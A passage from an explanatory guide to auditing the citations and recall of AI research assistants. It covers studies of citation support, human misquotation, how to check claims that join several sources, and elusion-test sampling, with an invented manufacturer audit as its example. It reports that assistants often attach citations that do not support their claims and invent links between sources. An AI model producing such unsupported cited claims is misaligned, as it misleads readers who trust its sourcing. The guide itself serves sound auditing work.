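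For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. The share of facts supported by those pages ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 Mini also had the widest gap between support and the other two measures, with 99% of its links working and 87% of its pages relevant. Three open-source models scored between 24% and 51% on support and usually failed to produce a cited report.

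Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92%, but the rate for support fell.

| Maximum tool calls | Support, GPT-5.4 | Support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
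| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They summarise this as an average fall of about 42%, which is the mean of drops of 62 and 22 percentage points. They attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model mixes up its sources more often when it has to combine more material. This explanation is plausible, but the design of the tests does not rule out others.

The judge of relevance saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps two printed pages. That may be enough to identify a topic but too little to check a fact that could be anywhere in a long report. Onweller and colleagues don't state how much text the judge of factual support saw. If it had a similar limit, it would have rejected accurate claims whose evidence came after the cutoff. Deeper searches might also lead to longer documents, and the limit could then explain part of the decline.

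The judge also gave a zero whenever it was uncertain. A failed claim might therefore be contradicted by the source, absent from it, or hard to judge, and the published scores don't show how many failures were of each kind.

The rule for pairing sentences with citations may matter most. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences that had none. A four-sentence paragraph with one citation at the end therefore produced four tests. If the source supported only the last sentence, the paragraph scored 25%, even if the citation was meant only for that sentence. The rule makes some sense, because writers often use one citation for several sentences and readers can't tell which ones it covers. But it penalises long paragraphs with few citations, and the reports may have contained more of these as the searches grew.

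The samples may also be small. Onweller and colleagues report using 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% fit 30 questions, or a multiple of 30, not 130. They don't give the number of claims at each search depth. The scores at two tool calls would fit samples as small as 14 claims for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. The exact 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 5 runs from 28% to 99%. GPT-5.4's drop looks too large to be sampling error, but Claude Opus 4.6's smaller drop is less certain.

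Even so, other studies have also found citations that look right but don't support their claims. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with web search in 2025, its market analyses contained an average of 11.1 invalid links, 10.1 off-topic links and 43.8 unsupported claims. These are counts, not rates, and a claim with five bad citations adds five to the last figure, but most of the errors were clearly at step 4.

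*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. It recorded each answer in two grids, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix shows which sources each statement cites, and the factual support matrix shows which sources an AI judge found to support it. Comparing the two can reveal that an assistant had the right source but cited the wrong one.

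Five of their eight measures come from these grids: uncited sources, unsupported statements, source necessity (the share of sources that the answer needs), citation accuracy and citation thoroughness. The other three cover relevant statements, one-sided answers and overconfident answers. Citation accuracy is the same as citation precision. Citation thoroughness is the share of all possible accurate citations that the answer includes. It is easy to confuse with citation recall, but the two can differ greatly.

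To see why, suppose the four-claim warehouse report also lists among its sources a staff newsletter that repeats the findings in A and B. There are now five pairs of a claim and a supporting source, and the report cites two of them, so its thoroughness is 40%. Citing the newsletter too would raise that score, even though the newsletter adds no evidence. The share of unsupported statements is only 25%, because C is on the source list and supports claim 3, even though the report doesn't cite it there. An auditor who compares published scores has to check which of these measures each study used.

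GPT-5's deep research mode had the highest citation accuracy, at 79%, while its ordinary search mode scored 31%. Here the mode that did more research cited more accurately, which should be weighed against the results on search depth. Some of the other figures look unreliable. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the paper reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements were not supported by any listed source, but also that 58% of the citations were accurate, and it is hard to see how both could be true. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table of results and 40.3% in the text.

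All three studies relied on AI judges, which also make mistakes. The studies' results are a good reason to check an assistant's citations, but they can't replace checking a sample of citations from the report in question.

### How often human authors misquote their sources

Journal articles misquote their sources too. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies that compared statements in medical articles with the sources they cited, and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and 11.9% were seriously wrong. A "quotation" here is any statement that cites a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. An update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% were seriously wrong.

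The lower figures come from a different way of calculating the error rate, not from authors becoming more careful. Many of the studies had counted references instead of quotations, and authors cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. An article with 25 errors and 100 references appears to have an error rate of 25%, but if it cites those references 156 times, the rate is 16%. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies this way, the total error rate came to 17.0%, and they found no improvement since the 1980s. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* made a similar correction for original research articles and estimated 14.5%.

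The errors resemble those that AI research assistants make. In one minor error, an article referred to 42 patients when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A major error was a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, citing sources that don't mention the disorder. Baethge and Jergas's total also includes second-hand quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper.

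The human error rate of 17% can't be compared directly with the 23% to 61% of claims that failed in the study by Onweller and colleagues, because the two figures rest on different rules. The human studies covered statements that authors had deliberately tied to a reference, and two people usually judged each one. Onweller and colleagues also tested neighbouring sentences that had no citation, and counted uncertain cases as failures. The assistants may well be worse, but a fair comparison would apply one protocol to both. Peters and Chin-Yee came closer to this with their medical articles, and found that the expert writers' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. A 17% error rate is also not a sensible target for the manufacturer, because it has to act on the report.

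Human misquotation also affects the audit directly, because the assistant's sources may misreport what earlier papers found. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one medical belief through 242 papers and 675 citations. The belief was that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, is produced in and damages the muscles of patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Ten of the papers had data that bore directly on whether the protein was present in these muscles. The four that supported the belief received 94% of the citations to these data, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received 6%.

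Some of the papers that did cite unfavourable data changed its meaning. One study had found none of the protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation. Greenberg calls this *citation diversion*. He also traced the 37 citations for a related claim, that the protein builds up before other damage appears. Nine led to papers with nothing on the timing, and he calls these *dead-end citations*. In another case, a paper said only that something "may" be true, and the papers that cited it stated it as fact, although nobody had produced new evidence.

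The problem also affects statistics about irrigation. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps thousands of documents that repeat figures about irrigation, food and water, and finds the citation chains that end in a document that either gives no source for the figure or doesn't contain it.

An assistant that cites one of these later papers can pass all five steps, because the paper does contain the claim. For the manufacturer, this could happen if a safety review stated one site's tentative result as a general fact and the assistant repeated it accurately. When a serious claim rests on a review or a passing mention, the auditor should follow the citations back to the document that reports the data and check the claim there.

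## Checking a claim that joins several passages

The auditor next checks the 40 joined claims in the invented report. Checking their citations one at a time can lead the auditor to reject a correct claim or accept an unsupported one. It would reject the correct claim that the year in which recorded injuries fell began with both the training and new forklifts, because neither passage A nor passage C supports all of it. It could accept the fabricated link between the lifting test and the fall in injuries, because each half of that sentence matches its source. The auditor therefore checks each half of a claim against its own source, then checks whether the passages together support the whole claim.

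### Joint support and minimal sets

A set of passages *S* jointly supports a claim *c* when a careful reader who accepts every passage in *S* must accept *c*. The set is *minimal* if removing any one passage would leave *c* unsupported. Passages A and C form a minimal set for the forklift claim because A doesn't mention the forklifts and C doesn't show that injuries fell. If the report also cited passage B, about the lifting test, the set would still support the claim but would no longer be minimal.

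The idea of a minimal set comes from the information scientist William Cooper, who used it in 1971 to define when a stored sentence is relevant to a question. In the "Evaluation" chapter of his textbook *Information Retrieval*, C. J. van Rijsbergen explains the definition with the question "Is hydrogen a halogen element?" The question becomes two opposite statements, that hydrogen is a halogen and that it is not. A group of stored sentences is a *premiss set* for one of these statements if the statement follows logically from the group. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence would mean that the statement no longer follows. A sentence is *logically relevant* to the question if it belongs to a minimal premiss set for either statement, and a document is relevant if it contains at least one such sentence.

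Because the definition covers both statements, evidence for "no" is as relevant as evidence for "yes". An auditor testing a claim should therefore look for passages that refute it as well as those that support it.

The definition also allows for repeated evidence. Suppose the minutes of a safety committee record the same fall from 40 to 30. Either the minutes or passage A forms a minimal set with passage C, so both are relevant, even though the claim needs only one of them. Citing both is useful if the two documents are independent, but not if the committee copied its figures from the same log. Passage B is not in any minimal set for the forklift claim, so citing it there is unnecessary.

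*Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997), a history of the concept that covers about 160 papers, describes two developments from 1973. Wilson argued that a definition of relevance needs probability and inductive logic as well as deduction. This matters for claims that contain "probably", because removing a passage may weaken such a claim without leaving it baseless, and the auditor then has to judge whether "probably" is still fair. Cooper distinguished logical relevance from *utility*, which also depends on factors such as accuracy and credibility; for example, a passage can be essential to an argument but come from an unreliable document.

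A collection of 5,000 documents will contain some contradictions, which cause a different problem. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Two injury logs with different totals for the same plant and year would therefore form a minimal premise set for any unrelated claim, such as that hydrogen is a halogen. Asking what a careful reader would conclude is a better test here, because nobody can accept both logs. The auditor should record the conflict and check whether the report mentions it.

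### The missing premise

Joint support is a demanding test because an argument can depend on a fact that is missing from the passages. Suppose someone knows that all halogens are in group 17 of the periodic table and that hydrogen is in group 1. To conclude that hydrogen is not a halogen, they also need the fact that no element is in two groups, which most people supply without noticing.

If the passages *S* support the claim *c* only with an added premise *b*, then *b* is the link, and the report must either cite a source for it or mark it as the assistant's inference. In the sentence about the lifting test, *b* might be "Better lifting prevented ten injuries that year", which neither passage contains.

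Some premise will always complete the argument, because "if these passages are true, the claim is true" works for any claim, even an absurd one. The auditor should therefore write *b* as a fact about the world that a document could confirm or contradict. For example, an injury log could show whether lifting caused the earlier injuries, and if the log showed that it didn't, the claim would fail.

### Five kinds of link

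The premise that goes missing depends on the kind of connection. Most joined claims in a report like the manufacturer's assert one or more of these five:

| Link | Premise that usually goes missing | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Same person or thing | Both documents describe the same person, site or course | What identifies them as the same, apart from a similar name? |
| Comparison | Both figures count the same kind of event, over the same period and for groups of known size | Would both methods give the same figure for the same events? |
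| Cause | Nothing else explains the change | What else changed at that place and time? |
| Time order | Each date is when the event happened, not when someone reported it | What does each date record? |
| Total or trend | The figures neither overlap nor leave gaps, and the counting rules stayed the same | Could an item count twice, drop out or change category? |

Errors about identity can be hard to notice because they spread. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describes how a mistake about the person or thing that connects two facts can send later searches towards "a coherent answer about the wrong subject". If an assistant confuses two industrial plants with similar names, every later citation may be about the wrong plant, yet agree with the others. A matching site code or street address is better evidence that the assistant has the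 right plant than agreement among the citations.

Comparisons often fail because they ignore the size of the groups. A plant with 12 injuries among 100 workers looks safer than one with 20 among 400, but its injury rate is 12%, compared with 5% at the larger plant. If the larger plant counts only injuries that keep someone off work, even the rates aren't comparable.

The word "and" can also link separate findings. Suppose one site ran a cheap, one-hour version of the training, and another site recorded fewer injuries after a three-day version. A report that calls the training "cheap and effective" describes a course that nobody has tested. *ScholarStack* (2026), a framework from Alibaba's DAMO Academy for storing research findings, requires each label to stay attached to the conditions of the result behind it and forbids combining labels from different results into one guarantee.

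Saying that one event followed another often suggests that the first caused the second. "Following the training, injuries fell" is accurate if the dates are right, but many readers will conclude that the training worked. The protocol should specify whether the auditor judges the literal wording or what an ordinary reader would conclude. For a serious claim, judging the reader's likely conclusion is safer, since the manufacturer will act on it.

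### A worked case: the northern plants

Suppose the invented report contains the claim "The training programme cut injuries at the northern plants in 2024." It cites two documents:

- Passage D: "Recorded injuries fell in 2024 at the sites that had adopted the training programme."
- Passage E: "The northern plants fitted new machine guards in 2024."

D and E together do not support the claim, because a careful reader could accept both and still think the northern plants never adopted the programme.

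**Removing each passage.** Without D, nothing connects the programme with injuries. Removing E makes the claim look slightly stronger, because E reports new guards, which could also explain any fall in injuries. E supports the claim only by mentioning the northern plants. The assistant may have cited it because it matched the place and the year.

**Naming the missing premise.** The claim needs three:

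- The northern plants had adopted the programme.
- Recorded injuries fell at the northern plants, and not just at other sites or in the combined total.
- The programme caused at least part of that fall.

The facts about adoption and the fall would support a more modest claim: "Recorded injuries fell in 2024 at the northern plants, which had adopted the programme and also fitted new guards that year." Once the causal premise is in the set, the auditor can remove D, E and the other two premises, because the causal premise is almost the same statement as the original claim and supports it by itself. The two citations make the original claim look well sourced, but no source supports its causal part.

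The auditor searches the whole collection, including the 4,800 documents that the assistant never opened, for a source that states or denies the claim. Software can help to find sentences about the same event. *ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) combined a retrieval model with a language model to suggest links between sentences in pairs of news articles, and between peer reviews and the papers they discussed. People approved 73% of the suggestions, more than twice the rate for good retrieval models alone. The language models tested (Phi-4, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o) are now old. The links show only that two sentences are related, so the auditor still has to judge what follows from them.

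Suppose the search turns up a schedule showing that the northern plants adopted the programme in January 2024, along with their injury logs:

| Recorded injuries at the northern plants (invented) | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At machines that received new guards | 50 | 22 |
| Everywhere else | 70 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 90 |

The schedule and the logs confirm that the site adopted the training and that injuries fell. They also weaken the claim that the training caused the fall, because injuries fell by 30 and 28 of that reduction came at the machines with new guards. The training may still have helped, particularly if it covered those machines. To separate the two effects, the auditor would look for similar sites that made only one of the changes. For now, the evidence doesn't support the claim, and the report should state that injuries fell after both changes, mostly at the newly guarded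 machines.

If the search had found nothing about the cause, the claim would still fail, with the verdict "not found".

### Discoveries and invented links

Don Swanson's 1986 fish oil hypothesis also joined papers that nobody had connected. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for finding such connections, describes his steps. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome included a few reports that patients had more viscous blood and less flexible red blood cells. Swanson then searched the literature on these blood factors for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil reduced viscosity and made red cells more flexible.

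The argument requires that the changes in the blood help cause the symptoms. If they are only a by-product of the disorder, reversing them may not help patients. Swanson claimed only a possible benefit. In a letter about the case, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) recalls the hypothesis that fish oil "might benefit Raynaud patients".

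The letter also reports a clinical trial by Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah at Albany Medical College. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil, and published the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). After six weeks, the median time before cold set off an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. They concluded that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another condition.

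The trial is better evidence for Swanson's conclusion than for the link he used to reach it, although he took it as support for his method. The trial's abstract gives a different reason to expect a benefit, which is that fish oil affects how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. The abstract reports finger blood pressure but not viscosity, so fish oil could have helped for reasons unrelated to Swanson's argument.

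The trial was also small. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack at a follow-up visit in 5 of 11 who took fish oil and 1 of 9 who took olive oil. They report a p-value of 0.05, but a two-sided exact test on those counts gives about 0.16, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

Swanson's success is also weak evidence of how often such arguments work. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranks the topics that share connections with Raynaud's in the medical literature. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th on a measure that also accounts for how strongly the topics are associated. On each measure, more than a thousand other topics ranked at least as high. A research assistant could write a persuasive paragraph about many of them, but most would probably lead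 to no discovery.

Whether a connection is a discovery or an invention therefore depends partly on how the report presents it. An auditor can accept "Fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's, if changes in the blood contribute to the symptoms" when the report cites each step. The word "might" isn't enough on its own, because almost anything might be true. The report also needs to show the reader the evidence for the connection and the premise that still needs testing.

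### Whether a sound inference should pass

Suppose a joined claim depends on a premise that the report doesn't mention, but the premise is true and the conclusion follows. Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether to pass the claim.

Wikipedia's no original research policy, as it stood in April 2024, bars editors from combining sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of them states. Editors can include such an argument only if a reliable source has already published it about the same topic. In one of the policy's examples, an editor pairs the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace with a count of 160 wars since its creation. Even if both facts are perfectly cited, joining them with "but" suggests that the UN has failed, while joining them with "and" and putting "only" before the number suggests that it has succeeded.

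By this rule, Swanson could not have introduced his hypothesis on Wikipedia, though editors could cite it after he published it elsewhere. The rule is sensible for an encyclopedia, which summarises published knowledge. But a manufacturer that asks an assistant to combine evidence from 5,000 documents wants conclusions that no single document contains, and the rule would forbid most of them. Even Wikipedia allows routine calculations, such as adding numbers or converting units, although editors should not compare statistics from sources that use different methods.

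There is a good argument for passing sound inferences. The reader gets a true conclusion from accurate evidence, and failing the inference would penalise correct reasoning. A strict audit could also encourage developers to remove conclusions and leave lists of facts. Readers would then have to connect the facts themselves, usually with less evidence, and nobody would audit the results.

The main argument against accepting a claim that relies on an unstated premise is that the auditor has to decide whether the premise is true. An auditor who already knows that the northern plants adopted the programme may supply that fact without noticing, and pass a claim that the assistant guessed. A colleague who doesn't know it would fail the same claim. The report's readers can't tell which parts came from a source, so if the premise later turns out to be false, they won't know which conclusions to reconsider.

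One workable rule is to leave an inference unmarked if it needs only logic, arithmetic or the ordinary meaning of words. If it needs a further fact, the report should cite or mark that fact, even when it is true. The protocol can exempt facts that any reader would grant, such as that a plant can't have injuries before it opens, if two people independently agree on the exemption.

Marking inferences is practical. *ScholarStack* stores each paper's own statements separately from interpretations that draw on several papers. Each interpretation has a stated scope and a list of evidence, with every item marked as supporting, opposing or limiting the interpretation. The system also records whether a paper's authors categorized their method themselves or the system inferred the category. A report based on records like these could show readers which connections the assistant had made.

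In the invented audit, 8 of the 40 joined claims contain links that their passages don't support, and the auditor finds no source for those links. Another 5 depend on a true premise that the report neither cites nor marks. The failure rate is 20% if these 5 pass and 32.5% if they don't, so the protocol must include a rule for such claims before checking begins. The auditor reports the 5 separately because adding a citation would fix them.

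Under the more lenient rule, the 8 faulty joined claims and the estimated 4 faulty single-source claims add up to 12 out of 120, or 10%. The auditor checked every joined claim, so the sampling error comes only from the single-source claims. The earlier hypergeometric range of 2 to 10 faults among those 80 claims gives a total of 10 to 18, or about 8% to 15% of the report's claims. Most of the estimated faults are in joined claims, which make up a third of the list.

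### How well AI systems join evidence

A study of Kosmos, an AI system for scientific research, provides one of the few direct comparisons between reported findings and conclusions that combine them. Kosmos analyses data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, reading an average of 1,500 papers per run. For the study, *Kosmos* (November 2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues took 102 statements from three of the system's reports, and expert scientists marked each one as supported or refuted.

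| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The gap between literature statements (23 of 28) and synthesis statements (11 of 19) is large, but 19 statements are too few to measure it well. These counts follow from the percentages. The exact 95% interval for the synthesis rate runs from about a third to four-fifths. A two-sided exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Statements from the same report may also share errors, which would weaken the evidence further.

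"Synthesis" in the study covers interpretations that connect the literature with data analysis, so it is not the same as a joined claim. The evaluators didn't see the cited papers or the original code. They tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They could therefore pass a true statement with an invented link, or fail a statement that followed from its cited papers if they found contrary evidence. The 57.9% estimates how often the conclusions were right, not how often the cited evidence supported them.

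Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation biology by checking whether random genes would do as well. One hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, CDO1 and OGT, predicts how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. Only 0.39% of 10,000 random genes correlated with the response as strongly as CDO1 did, but 34% correlated as strongly as OGT. Another hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes predicts when prostate cancer will return. The set ranked patients better than most random sets did but didn't separate their levels of risk unusually well. The researchers judged the CDO1 result well supported and the 12-gene result uncertain.

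They judged the remaining hypothesis false. The hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA repair genes would respond more strongly through p53, a gene that helps cells handle damage. The correlation across four cell lines was weak and in the wrong direction, and 75.6% of random gene sets did at least as well. But with only four cell lines, the rankings would match perfectly or be exactly reversed by chance one time in twelve, so "not supported" is a safer verdict than "false".

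If the manufacturer attributes a fall in injuries to the training in its report, an auditor can check whether injuries also fell at sites that didn't adopt the training. A similar fall at those sites would weaken the claim, even if the explanation is plausible.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Evidence*, tested 16 systems that March on 296 questions in two languages. Their definition of hallucination includes asserting that one thing implies another when no evidence connects them, which is close to an invented link. GPT-5 graded each answer as right or wrong, and experts then reviewed the grades. Grok Deep Research had the best overall average, at 19.9%. The best result on each type of task was:

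| Task | Best system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of documents | Perplexity Deep Research | 10.8% |
| Combining or cross-checking sources | Perplexity Deep Research | 32.7% |
| Ranking and reordering information | Grok Deep Research | 26.3% |
| Rejecting false premises | Grok Deep Research and Qwen3 with reasoning | 46.9% |

Tasks that require combining or cross-checking sources are the most similar to checking a claim that joins several passages. In one task, the system had to work out a figure from several reports, none of which stated it directly. In another, it had to identify an obscure person who had the same name as someone famous.

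Liu and colleagues chose obscure facts and misleading details to make the questions hard, and a system could fail because it never found the right page, so these scores don't mean that two-thirds of the joined claims in an ordinary report are wrong. The systems included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models were in use by December 2026, so an auditor should look for current scores. Tools for tracking searches and checking links may help. Adding the link-checking tools to a version of GPT-5 that already tracked its searches raised its score from 10.5% to 13.3%.

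Every system scored zero on one task, which asked for the same figure from several companies' reports, some of which didn't contain it. A correct answer had to leave the missing figures blank. The manufacturer's auditor should therefore be suspicious of a comparison table with no empty cells, and check that each figure appears in the document for that site.

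## Estimating which relevant documents the assistant missed

Two lawyers defending a large company once had a computer search about 40,000 documents until they believed it had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but it had found only about 20%. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, discovered the shortfall by looking among the documents the lawyers had never seen. The manufacturer's auditor needs to do the same, because most checks so far have started from a claim in the report.

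### How Blair and Maron measured recall

The software was IBM's STAIRS, which retrieved documents containing the words in a query. The lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers judged the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Searching for a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. Blair and Maron calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests. Precision averaged 79%, while recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. They used the other 11 to check their methods.

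To measure recall, the researchers needed to know how many relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a manageable random sample of the whole database would have contained too few relevant documents to count reliably. They instead sampled from groups of documents that the searches had narrowly missed. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) explains how they chose these groups. If a successful query required four terms, they could look at documents with any three of the terms but not the fourth, and then at documents with only two or one. Four terms give 14 non-overlapping groups. The lawyers judged random samples from the groups without knowing that these weren't ordinary search results, and the researchers scaled up the counts from the samples to the full groups.

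The recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted only the missed documents in the groups they sampled. Blair and Maron thought they might not have found even half of the missed documents. Blair points out that a less thorough evaluator will find fewer misses and so report a higher recall.

The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Documents about a "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing these alternative names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

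Narrowing a search made it miss more relevant documents. In one of Blair and Maron's illustrations, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one term, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of another, which appears in 60% of them. If all four events are independent, the searcher has only a 12.6% chance of retrieving a given relevant document with a query that requires both terms (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6).

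The lawyers could not easily tell that they were missing documents, because about four in five of those they received were relevant and the results gave no sign of what was missing. Don Swanson, who later proposed the fish oil hypothesis, had already described this mistake in 1960 as the "fallacy of abundance", the illusion that little remains hidden once a search has found plenty of material on a subject. Someone reading an assistant's long list of good sources can easily make the same mistake.

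Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, write that nobody had contradicted the study's result in 35 years. They cite later tests in which keyword searches had an average recall of 22% and 24%, but also one with 57%, so recall is not always close to 20%. Modern search software also matches texts by meaning, and would probably connect an "unfortunate situation" with an accident more often than STAIRS did. The finding that searchers overestimate their recall may have held up better. In a 2009 experiment that Grossman and Cormack also cite, most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

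### Sampling the unopened documents

The invented collection is small enough for the auditor to sample from all the unopened documents, not just from the groups most likely to contain relevant ones. Lawyers who exchange electronic documents before a trial call this an *elusion test*. ACEDS, an association for specialists in this work, describes it as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample estimates the share among all the documents set aside.

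The assistant in the invented audit left 4,800 documents unopened. The auditor draws 300 of them at random, applies the eligibility rules from the protocol and finds that 3 are relevant. That is 1%, and 1% of 4,800 is 48. The auditor has already found 52 relevant documents among the 200 that the assistant opened, so the estimate is:

> Recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 52 ÷ (52 + 48) = 52%

Here, a miss rate of only 1% means that the assistant never opened about half of the relevant documents, because 1% of such a large collection is still many documents.

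Three documents are also a thin basis for an estimate. The exact 95% interval for 3 in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or from 10 to 139 missed documents. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 84%. A larger sample narrows the range, as the following figures show for samples that all contain 1% relevant documents:

| Unopened documents sampled | Relevant | Estimated number missed (95% range) | Estimated recall (95% range) |
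|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 48 (10 to 139) | 52% (27% to 84%) |
| 600 | 6 | 48 (18 to 104) | 52% (33% to 75%) |
| 1,200 | 12 | 48 (25 to 84) | 52% (38% to 68%) |

At two minutes a document, the smallest sample takes 10 hours to read and the largest takes 40. Four times the work makes the range about half as wide. (These ranges use the binomial calculation, which is slightly too cautious for the largest sample.)

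Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the limit in the protocol. The limits from Cochrane's CESAR study are 80% for the estimate and 95% for the upper end of the interval. The assistant would fail both with the smallest sample, so the manufacturer could stop reading there. A manufacturer that required only 60% would have to read more, and might still not get a clear answer.

Even if none of the 300 documents were relevant, the true rate could still be as high as 1% under the rule of three, which would mean the same 48 missed documents. The auditor could then say with 95% confidence only that recall is at least about 52%.

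The auditor can also follow Blair and Maron and sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as among records from sites that ran the training. The estimate remains valid if the auditor samples every part of the pile and scales up the misses found in each part separately. Documents the auditor found in other ways don't belong in the calculation. For example, the auditor found the northern plants' injury logs through a targeted search, and adding them to the random sample would exaggerate the number of misses.

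### What the sample leaves out

An elusion test checks only the discarded documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that this can overestimate recall and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already judged. If a second reader rejected 5 of the auditor's 52 relevant documents, the estimate would fall to 47 ÷ 95, or 49%.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out a fuller test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). A party that used software to decide which documents people should read had to sample 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that a person had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read. An expert then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The auditor can copy this by mixing documents the assistant opened with ones it didn't open in a single batch. But a relevant document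 that the assistant opened and didn't use shouldn't count as a miss here, because the search found it.

Under the court's order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number is not decisive. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important, or marginal and repetitive. Suppose two of the three missed documents in the invented sample are copies of an evaluation that the assistant read. If the third shows that injuries fell just as much at a plant without the training, it could change the manufacturer's decision. The auditor should therefore describe every missed document in the sample, even if recall is high.

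Recall also falls at each stage of a search. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a keyword search, a ranking program and a human reader each catch 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process catches 34%. Similarly, if an assistant's search engine returns 80% of the relevant documents and the assistant opens 80% of those, it has opened 64% of the relevant documents. A software company's recall figure for its search engine therefore doesn't measure the recall of its assistant.

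The manufacturer's 5,000 documents were also selected at an earlier stage, and the elusion test can't detect a study that never got into the collection. The court's protocol has the same limit, because it assumes the parties have already established that their collection is adequate.

### Deciding when to stop looking

An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how many relevant documents the assistant missed, but the sample recovers only a few of them. To find the rest, the auditor can have software rank the 4,800 unopened documents by likely relevance, read from the top, and let the software update the ranking after each judgement. Grossman and Cormack have trademarked one version of this method as Continuous Active Learning. The method can save a lot of reading, but the auditor needs a rule for when to stop.

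A simple rule is to stop reviewing after, say, 100 irrelevant documents in a row. This assumes that the software ranks nearly all the relevant documents near the top. A relevant maintenance record that never mentions injuries might rank near the bottom, and a reviewer could stop after a long run of irrelevant documents without knowing the record was missed.

A statistical stopping rule tests what remains. Suppose the auditor reads 600 of the ranked documents and finds 40 more relevant ones, which brings the total to 92. The protocol requires 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. Since 92 is 80% of 115, no more than 23 relevant documents can remain among the 4,200 that are still unread. The auditor draws a random sample of *n* of these. If 24 relevant documents remained, the chance that the sample would miss them all is roughly:

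> (1 − *n*/4,200)<sup>24</sup>

Setting this equal to 5% gives a sample of about 490 documents. If none of them is relevant, the auditor can stop. For 90% recall, the auditor would have to rule out 11 remaining relevant documents instead of 24, which would take a sample of about 1,000 with no relevant documents in it.

If the sample contains a relevant document, the auditor has to return to the ranked list. Repeating the test until a sample contains no relevant documents is risky, because each attempt is another chance to stop too early by luck. The protocol should limit the number of attempts or use a stricter threshold for each one.

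Under another rule, the auditor first reads unopened documents at random until 10 are relevant, then works down the ranked list until it has reached all 10. The software must not learn from these 10. The chance of stopping with 70% or less of the pile's relevant documents is then 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. The drawback is the amount of reading needed to find the 10, which would be about 1,000 documents if 1% of the pile is relevant.

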